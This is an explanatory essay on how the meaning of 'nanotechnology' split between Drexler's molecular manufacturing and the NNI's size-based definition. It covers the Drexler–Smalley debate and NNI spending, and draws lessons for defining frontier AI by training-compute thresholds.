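# Defining nanotechnology and defining frontier AI: what the split over molecular manufacturing teaches

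## Two meanings of nanotechnology, and what a legal definition does

Most governments now use "nanotechnology" to mean research and manufacturing that exploit matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, a range where size alone can give a material new properties. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler had made the word famous in 1986 with a much narrower meaning. He used it for building objects from molecular parts that programmable machines put in place with atomic precision, which is now usually called molecular manufacturing or atomically precise manufacturing. The broad meaning became dominant around 2000, above all in the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), the United States programme that coordinates federal spending on the field. Governments went on to fund and regulate nanoscale materials and largely set Drexler's machines aside.

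Lawmakers in the United States and Europe have since also had to define frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence of its day. This meant identifying a changing technology by a feature that officials can measure. The word "nanotechnology" has been in use much longer, so its history may show what can go wrong.

### The nanometre scale

A nanometre is a billionth of a metre. A DNA molecule is about 2 nanometres wide, and a human hair is roughly 80,000. Materials can behave differently at such small sizes. A gold ring is yellow, for example, but gold particles about 20 nanometres across look ruby red when suspended in water. The metal is chemically the same, but in particles this small, light makes the free electrons swing back and forth together. The electrons respond most strongly to green light, so the particles absorb green and let red through.

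Other changes come from surface area. A one-centimetre cube has six square centimetres of surface, but cutting it into cubes 10 nanometres on a side raises the total to 600 square metres. Solids react mostly at their surfaces, so a substance that is inert as a lump may react readily as a fine powder. The 100-nanometre figure is a convention. Some materials change well below that size and others above it.

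### Drexler's proposal

The physicist Richard Feynman suggested in a 1959 lecture that ordinary machines could build smaller machines, which could build even smaller ones, down towards the molecular level. Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, proposed starting at the molecular level instead, with the machinery that cells already contain.

Drexler's path began with proteins. Genetic engineers could already direct bacteria to make novel proteins, and protein parts can assemble themselves. The ribosome, which makes the cell's proteins, comes together in a test tube from more than fifty different protein molecules. In 1981 nobody could predict how a natural protein chain would fold, but Drexler argued that an engineer does not have to. A chain of 1,000 amino acids has about 10^1300 possible sequences, so even if only one in 10^700 folded predictably, the designer would have far more candidates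 than anyone could use.

Engineers would then build machines from designed proteins. Living things already contain the kinds of parts needed, including a rotary motor (bacteria swim with one), struts, cables, and single chemical bonds that serve as bearings. The central idea is that such parts would make an arm able to hold a molecule and position it to atomic precision. Chemists ordinarily mix molecules in solution and rely on random collisions to bring the right ends together. An arm could carry a reactive group to one chosen bond in a large molecule and make the reaction happen only there. Because proteins need water and moderate temperatures, the first machines would build a second generation out of tougher, more tightly bonded material.

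Drexler argued by analogy with cells and factories, and acknowledged that he had no mathematical proof. On reliability, he pointed out that some cells copy DNA with about one error per hundred billion units, which is more accurate than most engineers need. Chemists later argued publicly about whether the analogy holds.

In 1986, Drexler took the proposal to a general audience in *Engines of Creation*, which divided all technology in two. "Bulk technology", from flint axes to silicon chips, handles atoms in large groups, while "molecular technology" handles them individually. Chips counted as bulk technology despite their small size because each transistor of the time still held trillions of atoms. Drexler used "nanotechnology" as a synonym for molecular technology, though the Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi had used the word in 1974 for precision machining. Drexler called the second-generation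 machines assemblers and expected them to bond atoms "in virtually any stable pattern", including that of another assembler.

Assemblers were meant to copy themselves because one working alone would be too slow. Suppose that an assembler places a million atoms a second. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms, so a single assembler would need more than a trillion years to produce it. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints Drexler's solution. He assumed that a complete replicator would contain a billion atoms, so at a million atoms a second it could copy itself in 1,000 seconds. Each copy would also copy itself, so the population would double thirty-six times in ten hours, reaching more than 68 billion. By his figures, the replicators would together weigh a ton within a day.

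In *Nanosystems*, Drexler (1992) supplied the physics and chemistry, with chapters on heat, friction, radiation damage, placement errors and how small parts add up to large products. The method for building large products is convergent assembly, in which tiny machines make blocks, larger machines join the blocks, and so on. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes a passage in which Drexler says that if every object consists of a thousand smaller pieces, only ten levels separate a car from molecules. The arithmetic is sound, since a thousand to the tenth power is 10^30 and a one-tonne car contains something like 10^28 atoms. Chris Worth's 1999 Slashdot review of *Nanosystems* reproduces its list of capabilities that Drexler thought physically possible, including the assembly of a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours) and factories that could double their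 own productive capacity in the same time.

Drexler himself warned of a "grey goo" scenario, in which a replicator that could feed on common materials outdoors might multiply faster than anyone could stop it and destroy living things as it spread. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) explained that he had described this worst case because he feared that the promised benefits would blind the public to the risks. By then he considered the scenario obsolete, because a desktop factory with its machinery fixed in place would do the work more simply and efficiently than free-floating replicators, so nobody would have a reason to build them. He still held that physical law permits runaway replication, but he now thought the main danger was what people would deliberately do with such factories, including making weapons.

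### Two technologies under one word

The products now called nanotechnology are modest by comparison. Manufacturers make the mineral particles in sunscreen by the trillion in ordinary chemical plants, and they apply stain-resistant coatings by dipping or spraying. Chip makers have shrunk their transistors far below the 1986 size, well into the range of the broad definition. But they still project patterns of light onto silicon, as they did when Drexler classed their work as bulk technology, and like the makers of sunscreen and coatings, they do not position individual molecules.

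The two meanings use different criteria, so they can classify the same object differently. Worth illustrated Drexler's sense by saying that a rocket motor built atom by atom is nanotechnology, but a train of tiny gears carved out of silicon is not. Under a definition based on size, gears smaller than 100 nanometres qualify, while the motor is a doubtful case at best. Read literally, a definition by size alone would also include much of biology, which nobody had in mind. The National Academies, which advise the United States government on science, noted in 2006 that the biological molecules and structures inside living cells operate at about 100 nanometres or less, and the National Institutes of Health had to clarify the federal wording for medical research.

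The disagreement matters for governance because the two kinds of nanotechnology also carry different risks, so regulating one does almost nothing to control the other. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that investigated the subject, knew of arguments that atomically precise manufacturing and closely related technologies could cause a global catastrophe, but knew of no such arguments about other forms of nanotechnology. Nanoparticles pose the same kinds of hazards as chemicals, such as being inhaled or building up in rivers.

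### What definitions are for

A definition of a technology can do at least three jobs for a government. It can direct money by determining which projects a funding programme may support. It can also trigger legal duties. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that the definitions in a statute set both the scope of the law and the authority of the agency that enforces it. Finally, a definition can shape a field's image. The review cites Murdick and colleagues, who found that the choice of definition for "AI research" affects which country appears to lead the field. Image mattered a great deal in nanotechnology. Drexler complained that scientists in the newly included fields, anxious to avoid being associated with grey goo, had been led to falsely deny his original ideas.

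A definition that works for funding research may work badly in law. A funding agency loses little if its definition admits a few too many projects, and broad, vague wording helps it recruit chemists, physicists and biologists to a common programme. But a company that could be fined needs to know beforehand whether the definition covers it. The legal scholar Jonas Schuett, whose criteria the review adopts, says a legal definition should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. It should also be neither over-inclusive, covering things that do not pose the risk in question, nor under-inclusive, missing things that do.

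Both faults usually come from using a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what the rule is really about. Particle size is a proxy for unusual properties, and through them for hazard. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 shows how a proxy can fail. Its drafters wanted to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space, so they banned states from placing them "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a system that could send nuclear warheads through space on a path that was not strictly an orbit, which complied with the wording of the ban but defeated much of its purpose.

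Drafters cannot simply wait for a better proxy. Early in a technology's life nobody knows enough to choose well, and by the time they do, companies and agencies have settled around the first choice. (Students of technology policy call this the Collingridge dilemma.)

### How a definition drifts

Even a well-chosen definition may drift, in that the things it covers and the things its drafters meant to cover come apart over time.

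A term can lose part of its meaning when an agency or legislature rewrites its definition, or when a programme adopts the term but uses it differently. This happened to Drexler's "nanotechnology", which he had not expected to become the name of many almost unrelated fields. Rewording can also fix a definition, so some laws contain an update clause, which sets out who may change a definition, when, and by what procedure.

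A legal definition can also drift while its text stays the same, because the technology it covers changes. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", initially setting the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations a second. Ordinary machines soon passed it, so it no longer picked out unusual computers. Officials revised the threshold six times within a decade, but *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* judges that the controls still grew steadily less effective at keeping computing power from adversaries, and may have harmed American security by holding back the domestic industry.

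Drift is hardest to notice when its cause is a new use, because a definition with a long official record looks safe to borrow. For example, a drafter may copy into a chemicals law the size range that a funding agency wrote to sort research grants. The words and the particles are the same, but the drafter is now using size to judge harm, which the agency never tried to do.

### Frontier AI and the counting of operations

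"Frontier AI" was used loosely before it became a legal term. The British government built its 2023 AI Safety Summit around "frontier AI models", while writers on the subject often used the phrase interchangeably with "foundation model" and "generative AI", as the same review observes. The core idea is a general-purpose model that can write, program, reason and do much else, and is among the most capable of its time. Because the models that qualify change as better ones appear, several laws use a measurable proxy, the amount of computation used to train the model.

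A language model is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. To train it, a developer runs text through it in small pieces called tokens (a token is a short word or part of a longer one), and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the next token a little better. The unit of work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. For each token, the computer multiplies once and adds once per parameter to produce a prediction, which makes 2 operations. Working out the adjustments takes about 4 more. This gives a rule of thumb for the whole run:

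training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, about the size of the largest model Meta released in 2024, takes an estimated 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25, FLOP to train. The compute threshold at which extra legal duties begin is 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 under the main American laws. The model is well over the European threshold but only about a third of the way to the American one. To reach 10^26, its developer would have to train it on about 42 trillion tokens.

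A compute threshold appeals to lawmakers because a developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens in advance, and so can tell before training starts whether the law will apply. (For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only those parameters count.) But the laws are about what a model can do, and FLOP measure only the computation that goes into it. As hardware gets cheaper, more developers cross a fixed threshold with models that are no longer exceptional, just as ordinary computers came to exceed the export threshold of the 1990s. Better training methods also let a developer reach a given level of capability with less computation, possibly below the threshold. A compute threshold can therefore become both over-inclusive and under-inclusive even if its wording stays the same.

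## The National Nanotechnology Initiative's definition since 1999

The broad meaning of nanotechnology became official during a campaign for research money. Mihail Roco led the campaign. He was a mechanical engineer who had joined the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds basic research, in 1990 and soon started a small programme there on making nanoparticles. In November 1996 he gathered researchers and staff from several agencies to plan something larger, and in September 1998 the White House turned this informal group into an interagency working group with Roco as chairman.

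Scientists at the time variously defined nanotechnology by features below a given size, ultra-precise machining, very fine dispersions or patterns of atoms on a surface. Roco's group consulted experts in more than 20 countries and by 1999 had one definition meant to suit all of them. On 11 March that year, Roco had ten minutes at the White House to propose a half-billion-dollar programme. Roco (2007), in *National Nanotechnology Initiative*, recalls that the discussion lasted about two hours. Congress and the administration did not know the field, so explaining the term became one of the group's main tasks until President Clinton announced the NNI in January 2000.

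Roco holds that any definition of nanotechnology needs three elements. The structures must fall between the size of a single atom or molecule and about 100 nanometres. People must be able to measure and change matter at that scale, and they must use properties not found at larger scales. He thinks size alone is not enough because everything has structure at the nanoscale. Wood contains cellulose fibres a few nanometres wide, but a carpenter sawing a plank does not work on individual fibres.

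Work in chemistry, biology and chip design could all meet these conditions, and so could Drexler's assemblers if they were ever built. Open Philanthropy reads the NNI's definition as including atomically precise manufacturing, alongside carbon nanotubes, DNA origami (strands of DNA that fold into chosen shapes) and the scanning tunnelling microscope, which can image and move single atoms. The definition was broad enough from the start to allow molecular manufacturing, but gave it no special place.

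### How the wording changed

The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2000), which presented the programme to Congress that February, opens its definition with the idea of building large structures "atom by atom". That sentence would fit in *Engines of Creation*. The rest of the definition concerns materials and systems that have new or much better properties because of their nanoscale size, and covers far more research.

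The Office of Management and Budget, which assembles the president's budget, needed a rule to tell agencies which projects to report as nanotechnology. The National Research Council's review of the initiative, *Small Wonders, Endless Frontiers* (2002), prints the rule from Circular A-11, the office's instructions to agencies. The rule covers research at about 1 to 100 nanometres that aims to understand nanoscale phenomena and to "model, create, characterize, manipulate, and use" structures whose novel properties come from their size. It also covers building these structures into larger objects, as long as they are still controlled at the nanometre scale. The rule does not contain the phrase "atom by atom". The National Institutes of Health (NIH) posted the same text for medical researchers and explained that the definition was meant to cover nanotechnology at every federal agency.

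Later versions differ mainly in how much control they require. A text that the National Institutes of Health (2000) posted in June lists fewer activities but adds "control at the nanoscale". The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) quotes a stricter three-part definition from the NNI's website, which lists an "ability for atomic-scale control or manipulation" along with the size range and the novel properties. Applied strictly, this requirement would exclude most sunscreens and coatings. Agencies planned to spend $228 million on nanomaterials under the NNI that year, and it is unlikely that all of that spending would have met the requirement.

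Roco's one-sentence definition of 2007 describes nanotechnology as understanding, controlling and manipulating matter at the level of atoms, molecules and clusters of molecules to create things with new properties. He puts the lower limit at 0.1 nanometres, roughly the width of an atom. The NNI also adopted a one-sentence definition for its website, which annoyed some of Drexler's allies. In *A better nanotechnology definition*, a post for a group that Drexler co-founded, Christine found the previous text confusing but preferred it because its drafters had at least tried to require more than a particular size. She blamed a "distributive coalition", an alliance whose members share out public money. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President’s 2026 Budget* (2026) still uses almost the same sentence.

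| Version | Size range | New properties | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Science and Technology Council, February 2000 | 1 to 100 nm | "Novel and significantly improved", due to nanoscale size | "Atom by atom" |
| Office of Management and Budget, fiscal year 2001 | About 1 to 100 nm | Novel, because of small or intermediate size | Manipulation is one of several listed activities |
| National Institutes of Health, June 2000 | About 1 to 100 nm | Novel, because of small or intermediate size | "Control at the nanoscale" |
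| NNI website, as quoted by the National Research Council in 2006 | About 1 to 100 nm | Novel, because of small or intermediate size | "Atomic-scale control or manipulation" |
| Roco, 2007 | About 0.1 to 100 nm | "Fundamentally new", because of small structure | Of atoms, molecules and clusters |
| National Science and Technology Council, 2026 | About 1 to 100 nm | "Unique phenomena enable novel applications" | "Understanding and control of matter" |

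The NNI's definition always kept the upper limit of 100 nanometres and the requirement of something new, but only some versions mentioned atoms. Its text therefore mostly did not drift, contrary to the common claim. Even the wording of February 2000, which was the closest to Drexler's, included far more than he had meant by "nanotechnology".

Any of these versions, read literally, could still cover much of biology, which was a problem for the National Institutes of Health (NIH). *Nanotechnology at NIH* explains that the agency avoided reclassifying most of its basic research by counting a project only if scientists use nanotechnology tools and concepts to study biology, engineer biological molecules for functions very different from their natural ones, or manipulate living systems more precisely than long-established methods allow. Under these rules, a study of how an ordinary protein folds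 does not qualify merely because the protein is small. A technique that meets the precision requirement when it is new should stop meeting it once biologists have used it for years.

### Did agencies relabel old work?

The NNI funds no research. Its reported total is the sum of what agencies say they spend from their own budgets on their own missions. An agency could therefore add to the total by starting new projects or by labelling existing ones as nanotechnology. Agencies had a reason to apply the label broadly because the White House treated nanotechnology as a priority.

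Part of the growth in reported federal spending before the initiative's launch came from a broader definition of nanotechnology. An earlier survey put spending at about $116 million in 1997, counting only work to make and use nanostructures and leaving out research that merely observed and described nanoscale phenomena. The National Science and Technology Council acknowledged that its estimate of $270 million for 2000 used a broader definition, so the two figures don't show how much research actually grew. Roco later printed both in a single series of annual figures, with a note that the estimates follow the NNI's definition. The series makes spending appear to have more than doubled in three years.

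The most direct evidence of relabelling concerns the 2002 fiscal year, when reported spending rose by about $140 million. Some officials on the programme's coordinating committee told the National Research Council that 25 to 30 per cent of the increase came from existing research that agencies had reclassified or reallocated. That is $35 million to $42 million, or 6 to 7 per cent of the year's total. For the 2003 request, officials said that only the NSF and NIH had any new money in their increases, which made up $24 million of the $105 million increase for the whole programme. If the officials were right, more than three-quarters of the proposed growth was money that agencies already had, a larger share than in 2002.

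The officials did not distinguish between reallocating money, as when a manager ends a project on ordinary polymers to pay for one on nanotubes, and reclassifying projects, as when a manager renames the polymer project but the research stays the same. Roco welcomed changes in the research itself, and credited the NNI's bottom-up approach with persuading scientists to support redirecting funds to nanotechnology.

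Some agencies reported less nanotechnology research than they might have. NIH could have relabelled a good deal of molecular biology as nanotechnology but chose not to, and the National Research Council noted in 2006 that some agencies were doing nanotechnology research that the total did not include. Roco's data on grants do not show whether scientists were taking up new work or describing old work in fashionable terms. By his count, nanoscale science made up about 11 per cent of NSF awards in 2005, but he found the awards by searching for keywords, and such a count rises in either case.

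Agencies relabelled older work as nanotechnology, at least in the programme's early years, but the evidence does not show that relabelling explains most of the programme's growth. The practice was easy to defend because the definition was broad and much of the older work met it.

### Spending since 2000

The table gives spending by fiscal year, which begins the previous October. The figures for 2000 and 2001 come from the National Research Council, those for 2005 from Roco, and the rest from the National Science and Technology Council. Roco's figures omit about $100 million that Congress directed to particular defence projects.

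| Millions of dollars | 2000 | 2001 | 2005 | 2024 | 2025 (estimate) | 2026 (request) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | 97 | 150 | 335 | 453 | 404 | 131 |
| Defense (now Department of War) | 70 | 123 | 252 | 374 | 361 | 394 |
| Energy | 58 | 88 | 208 | 470 | 448 | 368 |
| National Institutes of Health | 32 | 40 | 165 | 765 | 762 | 459 |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology | 8 | 33 | 79 | 53 | 45 | 38 |
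| NASA | 5 | 22 | 45 | 80 | 57 | 27 |
| Others | 0 | 8 | 16 | 53 | 46 | 31 |
| Total | 270 | 464 | 1,100 | 2,248 | 2,122 | 1,449 |

NIH's share of the total grew from 12 per cent in 2000 to 36 per cent in 2025, while the NSF's fell from 36 to 19 per cent. The programme Roco built while at the NSF is now largely medical. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* put federal investment from 2001 through 2015 at about $20.9 billion. The running total, including the 2026 request, is nearly $47 billion.

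In May 2025 the White House asked Congress for $1.45 billion for the programme, almost a third less than its 2025 level. The NSF's nanotechnology funding would fall by two-thirds, while the military's would rise by 9 per cent. A year earlier, the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *NNI Supplement to the President’s 2025 Budget* had requested a record $2.2 billion. Twenty departments, agencies and commissions still take part in the programme, but its purpose may change. The National Academies' 2025 review, *Securing U.S. Nanotechnology Leadership Through Renewed and Expanded Infrastructure*, recommends that Congress reauthorise and reorient the programme. It proposes the new name National Nanotechnology Infrastructure, with agencies concentrating on shared laboratories and equipment. The government said in April 2026 that it was still considering the recommendations.

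Comparisons over such a long period are rough, partly because agencies still change what they count. NASA's recent figures include work by its science directorate that it did not report in earlier years. In 2008 NIH changed how it categorises projects, which can alter its total without any change in the research. The National Science and Technology Council's spending chart also omits $2.9 billion in supplemental money that a federal biomedical agency invested in 2020, which was more than the programme's ordinary spending in any year in the table.

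The definition came to cover ordinary computer chips, with no change to its size range, as the industry made their structures smaller. Roco noted in 2007 that the spending estimates did not include microelectronics. Microelectronics had been easy to exclude at the launch, because the chip industry's roadmap ended around 2010 with structures of 100 nanometres, the upper limit of the range. Research on future "nanoelectronics" counted, but ordinary chip-making did not. The 2026 supplement describes semiconductor technologies as having "long been at the nanoscale", and many of the investments it lists are for microelectronics.

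### What the launch promised and what the money bought

The government promoted this broad programme with images from the narrow one. In *Will Small be Beautiful?*, a historian's account of the campaign, McCray (2005) finds few traces of Drexler in the early planning. Roco wanted to rid the subject of exaggerated claims, and the report of his group's 1997 workshop was sober. Visionary claims appeared as the push for funding grew. In April 1998 Neal Lane, whom McCray identifies as Clinton's science adviser, told a House subcommittee about manufactured objects that could repair themselves or change their properties, an idea McCray traces to Drexler's writings. A government brochure for the public, *Nanotechnology: Shaping the World Atom by Atom*, retold the story of Feynman's lecture and showed the letters "IBM", which two of the company's researchers had spelled out with 35 xenon atoms.

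Clinton announced the NNI at Caltech, where Feynman had given his lecture, beneath a picture of the Western Hemisphere made with gold atoms. He spoke of manipulating matter at the atomic and molecular level, then asked his audience to imagine materials ten times as strong as steel, the Library of Congress in a device the size of a sugar cube, and tests that detect tumours of only a few cells. Better composites, storage media and medical imaging would be enough to achieve these, without an assembler.

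Supporters also argued to Congress that the NNI would fund ordinary science. Richard Smalley, a Nobel-winning chemist who later became Drexler's best-known opponent, testified in June 1999 that nanotechnology was "intrinsically small science", suited to grants for individual researchers. The following year he told senators that physics and chemistry were at nanotechnology's core. As McCray sums up the argument, a vote for the NNI was a vote for basic research and education.

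Several of the launch report's examples were existing products. They included magnetic sensors for reading computer disks and catalysts with pores about a nanometre wide, which were the basis of an industry worth more than $30 billion a year. The report acknowledges that chemists had developed the catalysts without the new instruments for seeing and handling matter at the nanoscale. Because the definition could count such products as nanotechnology, the programme could point to successes before it had spent any money.

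The agencies' budgets matched these examples better than they matched the brochure. Of the $1,054 million that agencies planned to spend in 2006, $234 million was for basic phenomena, $228 million for materials, and $244 million for devices and systems. Another $219 million was for instruments, measurement standards and research facilities. Only $47 million, less than 5 per cent, was for manufacturing at the nanoscale, and no category was specifically for molecular manufacturing. The Foresight Institute, the group that published Christine's post, says that the large majority of NNI support was not aimed at atomically precise manufacturing.

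Some NNI money went to related work. Roco counted about 400 projects in 2005, roughly a tenth of the NNI's total, on "molecular assembling", nanoscale devices and the handling of individual atoms. His examples include molecules that Samuel Stupp of Northwestern University designed to arrange themselves into a desired material, without Drexler's programmable machines.

### Roco's account and Drexler's

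Roco says the definition turned scattered specialities into a field. He cites an outside committee that reviewed the NSF's work in 2004 and credited the investment with creating an interdisciplinary community of nanoscale scientists and engineers. About 60 other countries announced their own programmes. He also remembers overcoming several waves of scepticism. People first objected to "pseudoscientific" claims and then worried about grey goo, so he had good reason to keep self-copying machines out of the programme's language. But he did not rule out complex molecular systems. He planned to start with simple materials in 2001 to 2005 and expected active "nanosystems" at the molecular level after 2015. On this view, the government had scheduled the harder goals for later, and Drexler had no grounds to say that it had abandoned them.

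Drexler (2004), in *Nanotechnology*, describes the same events as a loss. He argues that his vision, which he credits to Feynman, made the word exciting and started an international race for funding. He says a "vastly broadened definition" then let specialists in unrelated fields share in the excitement. He writes that the resulting coalition misunderstood the original idea, distrusted its promise and feared how the public would view its dangers.

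Drexler is right that the programme used the appeal of atom-by-atom construction to raise money for other research. McCray's history and the budget categories both support this claim. But Drexler overstates how loose the definition was when he describes it as including any technology with nanoscale features. Every official version required more than that, even if agencies were sometimes lenient in applying it.

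His account also makes the change look more sudden than it was. Japan's trade ministry had pledged about $225 million for nanotechnology in 1991, mainly to help the country's electronics industry, so a government was already using the word broadly nine years before the NNI. In The New Atlantis, an American journal, a writer replying to an article on the subject disputes the story that chemists and materials scientists hijacked a programme founded on Drexler's vision, calling it a "futurists' fable". The early planning supports this view, since Roco's group had been working on particles, materials and devices before anyone at the White House spoke of building atom by atom.

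Both accounts describe a definition that united people who had little else in common, but they differ on whether that was an achievement. McCray (2013), in *The Once & Future Nano King*, takes a similar view, treating nanotechnology more as a way of organising research across distant fields than as a technology. By then Drexler had stopped trying to claim the word "nanotechnology", and in his book *Radical Abundance* he wrote of "atomically precise manufacturing" instead.

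## The dispute over molecular assemblers and the study Congress ordered

In April 2000, three months after President Clinton announced the NNI, *Wired* magazine published an essay that made molecular assemblers a public fear. Its writer, Bill Joy, was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, so readers could not easily dismiss him as an enemy of technology. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanoscale machines pose a danger that nuclear weapons do not, because they can copy themselves. Nuclear weapons also require rare materials and large installations. Joy feared that the new technologies would require only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups.

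Joy had admired *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s, but physicists later persuaded him that Drexler's machines might not work, or at least not soon. He changed his mind in the summer of 1999, when the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, in which single molecules serve as circuit elements, had become practical. Joy concluded that the breakthrough leading to assemblers was likely within twenty years, but no one had built an assembler by 2020. His inference was weak because a molecule that switches a current does not pick up other molecules and bond them in chosen places, and engineers can build such circuits without an assembler. Joy had taken progress in nanotechnology in the broad sense as evidence about Drexler's machines, an easy mistake when both have the same name.

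Bill Joy repeated Drexler's grey goo warning and added that a simple laboratory accident might release the replicators. He proposed that scientists give up the most dangerous lines of research. Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey*, about a swarm of tiny machines that hunts people, brought the fear to a larger audience. Chemists who wanted federal money to study particles and nanotubes had to answer questions about machines that many of them thought impossible.

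### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, the Nobel-winning chemist who had testified for the NNI, tried to end the fear by arguing in Scientific American in September 2001 that assemblers could not exist. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, holds that Smalley wrote the article because Joy's essay threatened government funding. Drexler's allies had an interest in this explanation, but it is plausible. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) also reports that Smalley believed speculation about dangers put public support at risk. The chemistry has to be judged separately from his motive.

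Smalley agreed with Drexler that an assembler would have to copy itself to make anything in useful amounts, and he imagined one that placed a billion atoms a second. But he argued that no such machine could control its chemistry. In a reaction, the bonds near the reacting atoms affect one another, so the position of each atom depends on its neighbours. He estimated that a typical reaction involves five to fifteen atoms. A machine with full control would need a finger for each of them, and since fingers are made of atoms too, they would not all fit into a space about a nanometre across. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. His "sticky fingers" problem was that a finger would bond to the atom it carried and often could not release it in the right place.

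Drexler replied later that year with Robert Freitas, Ralph Merkle and others. They pointed out that many reactions have only two reactants. A machine can hold one still on a surface and bring up the other on a single tip, without gripping each atom separately. They accepted that stickiness would spoil some reactions but saw no reason to think it would spoil all of them. They also cited the ribosome, which could not build proteins if the two problems were as fundamental as Smalley said.

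The reply also disputed Smalley's figures. In *Nanosystems*, Drexler had proposed about a million operations a second, a thousandth of the speed Smalley assumed. At Smalley's speed, according to the reply, the machines would overheat and fall apart within milliseconds.

The dispute reached most chemists on 1 December 2003, when Chemical & Engineering News, the news magazine of the American Chemical Society, printed four letters. The first was an open letter that Drexler had posted that spring. He wrote that none of his proposals used "Smalley fingers", because he had always meant to position reactive molecules, not individual atoms. His 1981 paper supports him. But in *Engines of Creation* he had promised machines that could bond atoms in almost any stable pattern, and Smalley, who said the book had started his work in nanotechnology, could easily have taken that to mean handling atoms one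 at a time.

In his second letter Drexler explained why the fingers were unnecessary. As two molecules come together, their atoms stay bonded to their neighbours, so nothing else has to hold them. This stickiness keeps the pieces in order. An illustration he supplied to the magazine shows how a tool might release its cargo. The tool carries a highly reactive carbon group to a strained double bond on the workpiece, where the group inserts itself without an energy barrier. The tool then twists by 90 degrees, which breaks one part of the double bond still connecting it to the group, and pulls away to break the other. This answers the sticky-fingers problem on paper for one reaction, which nobody had carried out.

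Smalley took Drexler's letter as agreement that the fingers would never work. He then extended the objection to larger building blocks, arguing that a molecule with many atoms would need even more fingers to keep them all in place. This does not follow if the molecule's own bonds mostly hold its atoms in place, as they do when a ribosome adds an amino acid to a protein. Smalley made a better version of the objection in his final letter, which did not rely on the fingers.

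### Enzymes, water and the list of possible reactions

Drexler had written that assemblers, "like enzymes and ribosomes", need no fingers. Smalley read this as an admission that the arm would have something like an enzyme at its end. He granted that such a tool could do precise chemistry, but asked where a self-copying nanobot would get it. The nanobot would seem to need a living cell inside it, with water and nutrients, and a way to choose the right enzyme, hold it correctly and detect damage to it.

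Smalley argued that the products would be limited too, because enzymes and ribosomes work only in water and so cannot build anything that is unstable in it. Living things do not make silicon crystals, steel, copper, aluminium or titanium, and without these materials a nanobot could hardly build a laser or a radio. If Drexler instead meant chemistry as selective as an enzyme's but without water, Smalley wanted him to explain it, because chemists had not found it in centuries of work.

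Smalley overstated enzymes' need for water. Alexander Klibanov and his colleagues had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes function in organic solvents containing almost no water. Drexler did not make this point, because his mature design, the desktop factory, contained no enzymes, living cells or roaming nanobots. He treated Smalley's questions about errors and damaged parts as ordinary engineering problems that a factory solves with spare capacity and tolerance for failure, and he referred Smalley to *Nanosystems* for the details.

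Drexler called this chemistry "machine-phase". As in his 1981 proposal, an arm would control where each reaction took place, preventing unwanted reactions by keeping other molecules apart. Chemical groups fixed beside the reactive one would provide the surroundings that a solvent or an enzyme normally provides. He added that reactants held in place vibrate against each other more than a trillion times a second, so a machine that held them together for a millionth of a second would give them about a million chances to react in the correct position. From such calculations he predicted a million reactions a second, with the reliability of a computer's switches.

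Drexler also noted that chemists already make metals, semiconductors, diamond and nanotubes without enzymes, in some cases by depositing material from a vapour. This answers Smalley's claim that the materials themselves are out of reach. But it does not show that a machine could build them to an exact atomic plan, since vapour deposition lays down atoms over a whole surface at once.

Smalley's best argument, made in his last letter, was that a mechanical arm cannot control all the atoms in a reaction. Chemists describe a reaction's progress as a path through a space with many dimensions, because the position of every atom involved can vary. Ten atoms have thirty coordinates, three each. An arm that moves a rigid tool sets only six quantities, three for its position and three for its angle, and does not directly control the rest. Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause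 a reaction, but thought it would usually be the wrong one. Drexler had said that an engineer could then change the reactants, their surroundings or the product. Smalley replied that he had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

By this stage, Drexler and Smalley agreed more than they seemed to. Neither believed in fingers that grip single atoms, and both accepted that positioning molecules can steer at least some reactions. They disagreed about how many reactions a machine could steer reliably, and whether these would be enough to build useful products, including more machines. Smalley offered no calculation to show that the number was small, while Drexler had calculations but few experiments to test them against. Settling the question required laboratory work.

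Drexler also left a gap in the route to his factory, which began with molecular machines that assemble themselves in solution. Much of Smalley's objection about water would apply to these machines, and they would eventually have to make parts for later machines that work without water. In the letters, Drexler does not explain how they would do this, beyond remarking that it would take a multistage engineering effort with many coordinated parts. Smalley treated the lack of a working strategy as a tacit admission that the idea could not work, but engineers may not yet be able to build something that physics allows.

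Smalley ended by recounting that he had recently spoken to about 700 pupils at schools near Houston and read the thirty best of their essays on being a "nanogeek". Nearly half assumed that self-copying nanobots were possible, and most were deeply worried about them. "You and people around you have scared our children", he told Drexler. Drexler had earlier warned that false reassurance would eventually fail and expose scientists to a backlash. Smalley died in 2005 without resuming the exchange.

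### Drawing the boundary of the field

The letters settled few questions about chemistry. Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, treat them as a contest over whose work counts as nanotechnology and who may speak for the field. Sociologists call such contests boundary work, and the outcome can affect who receives grants, what laws legislators write and whether citizens support the research.

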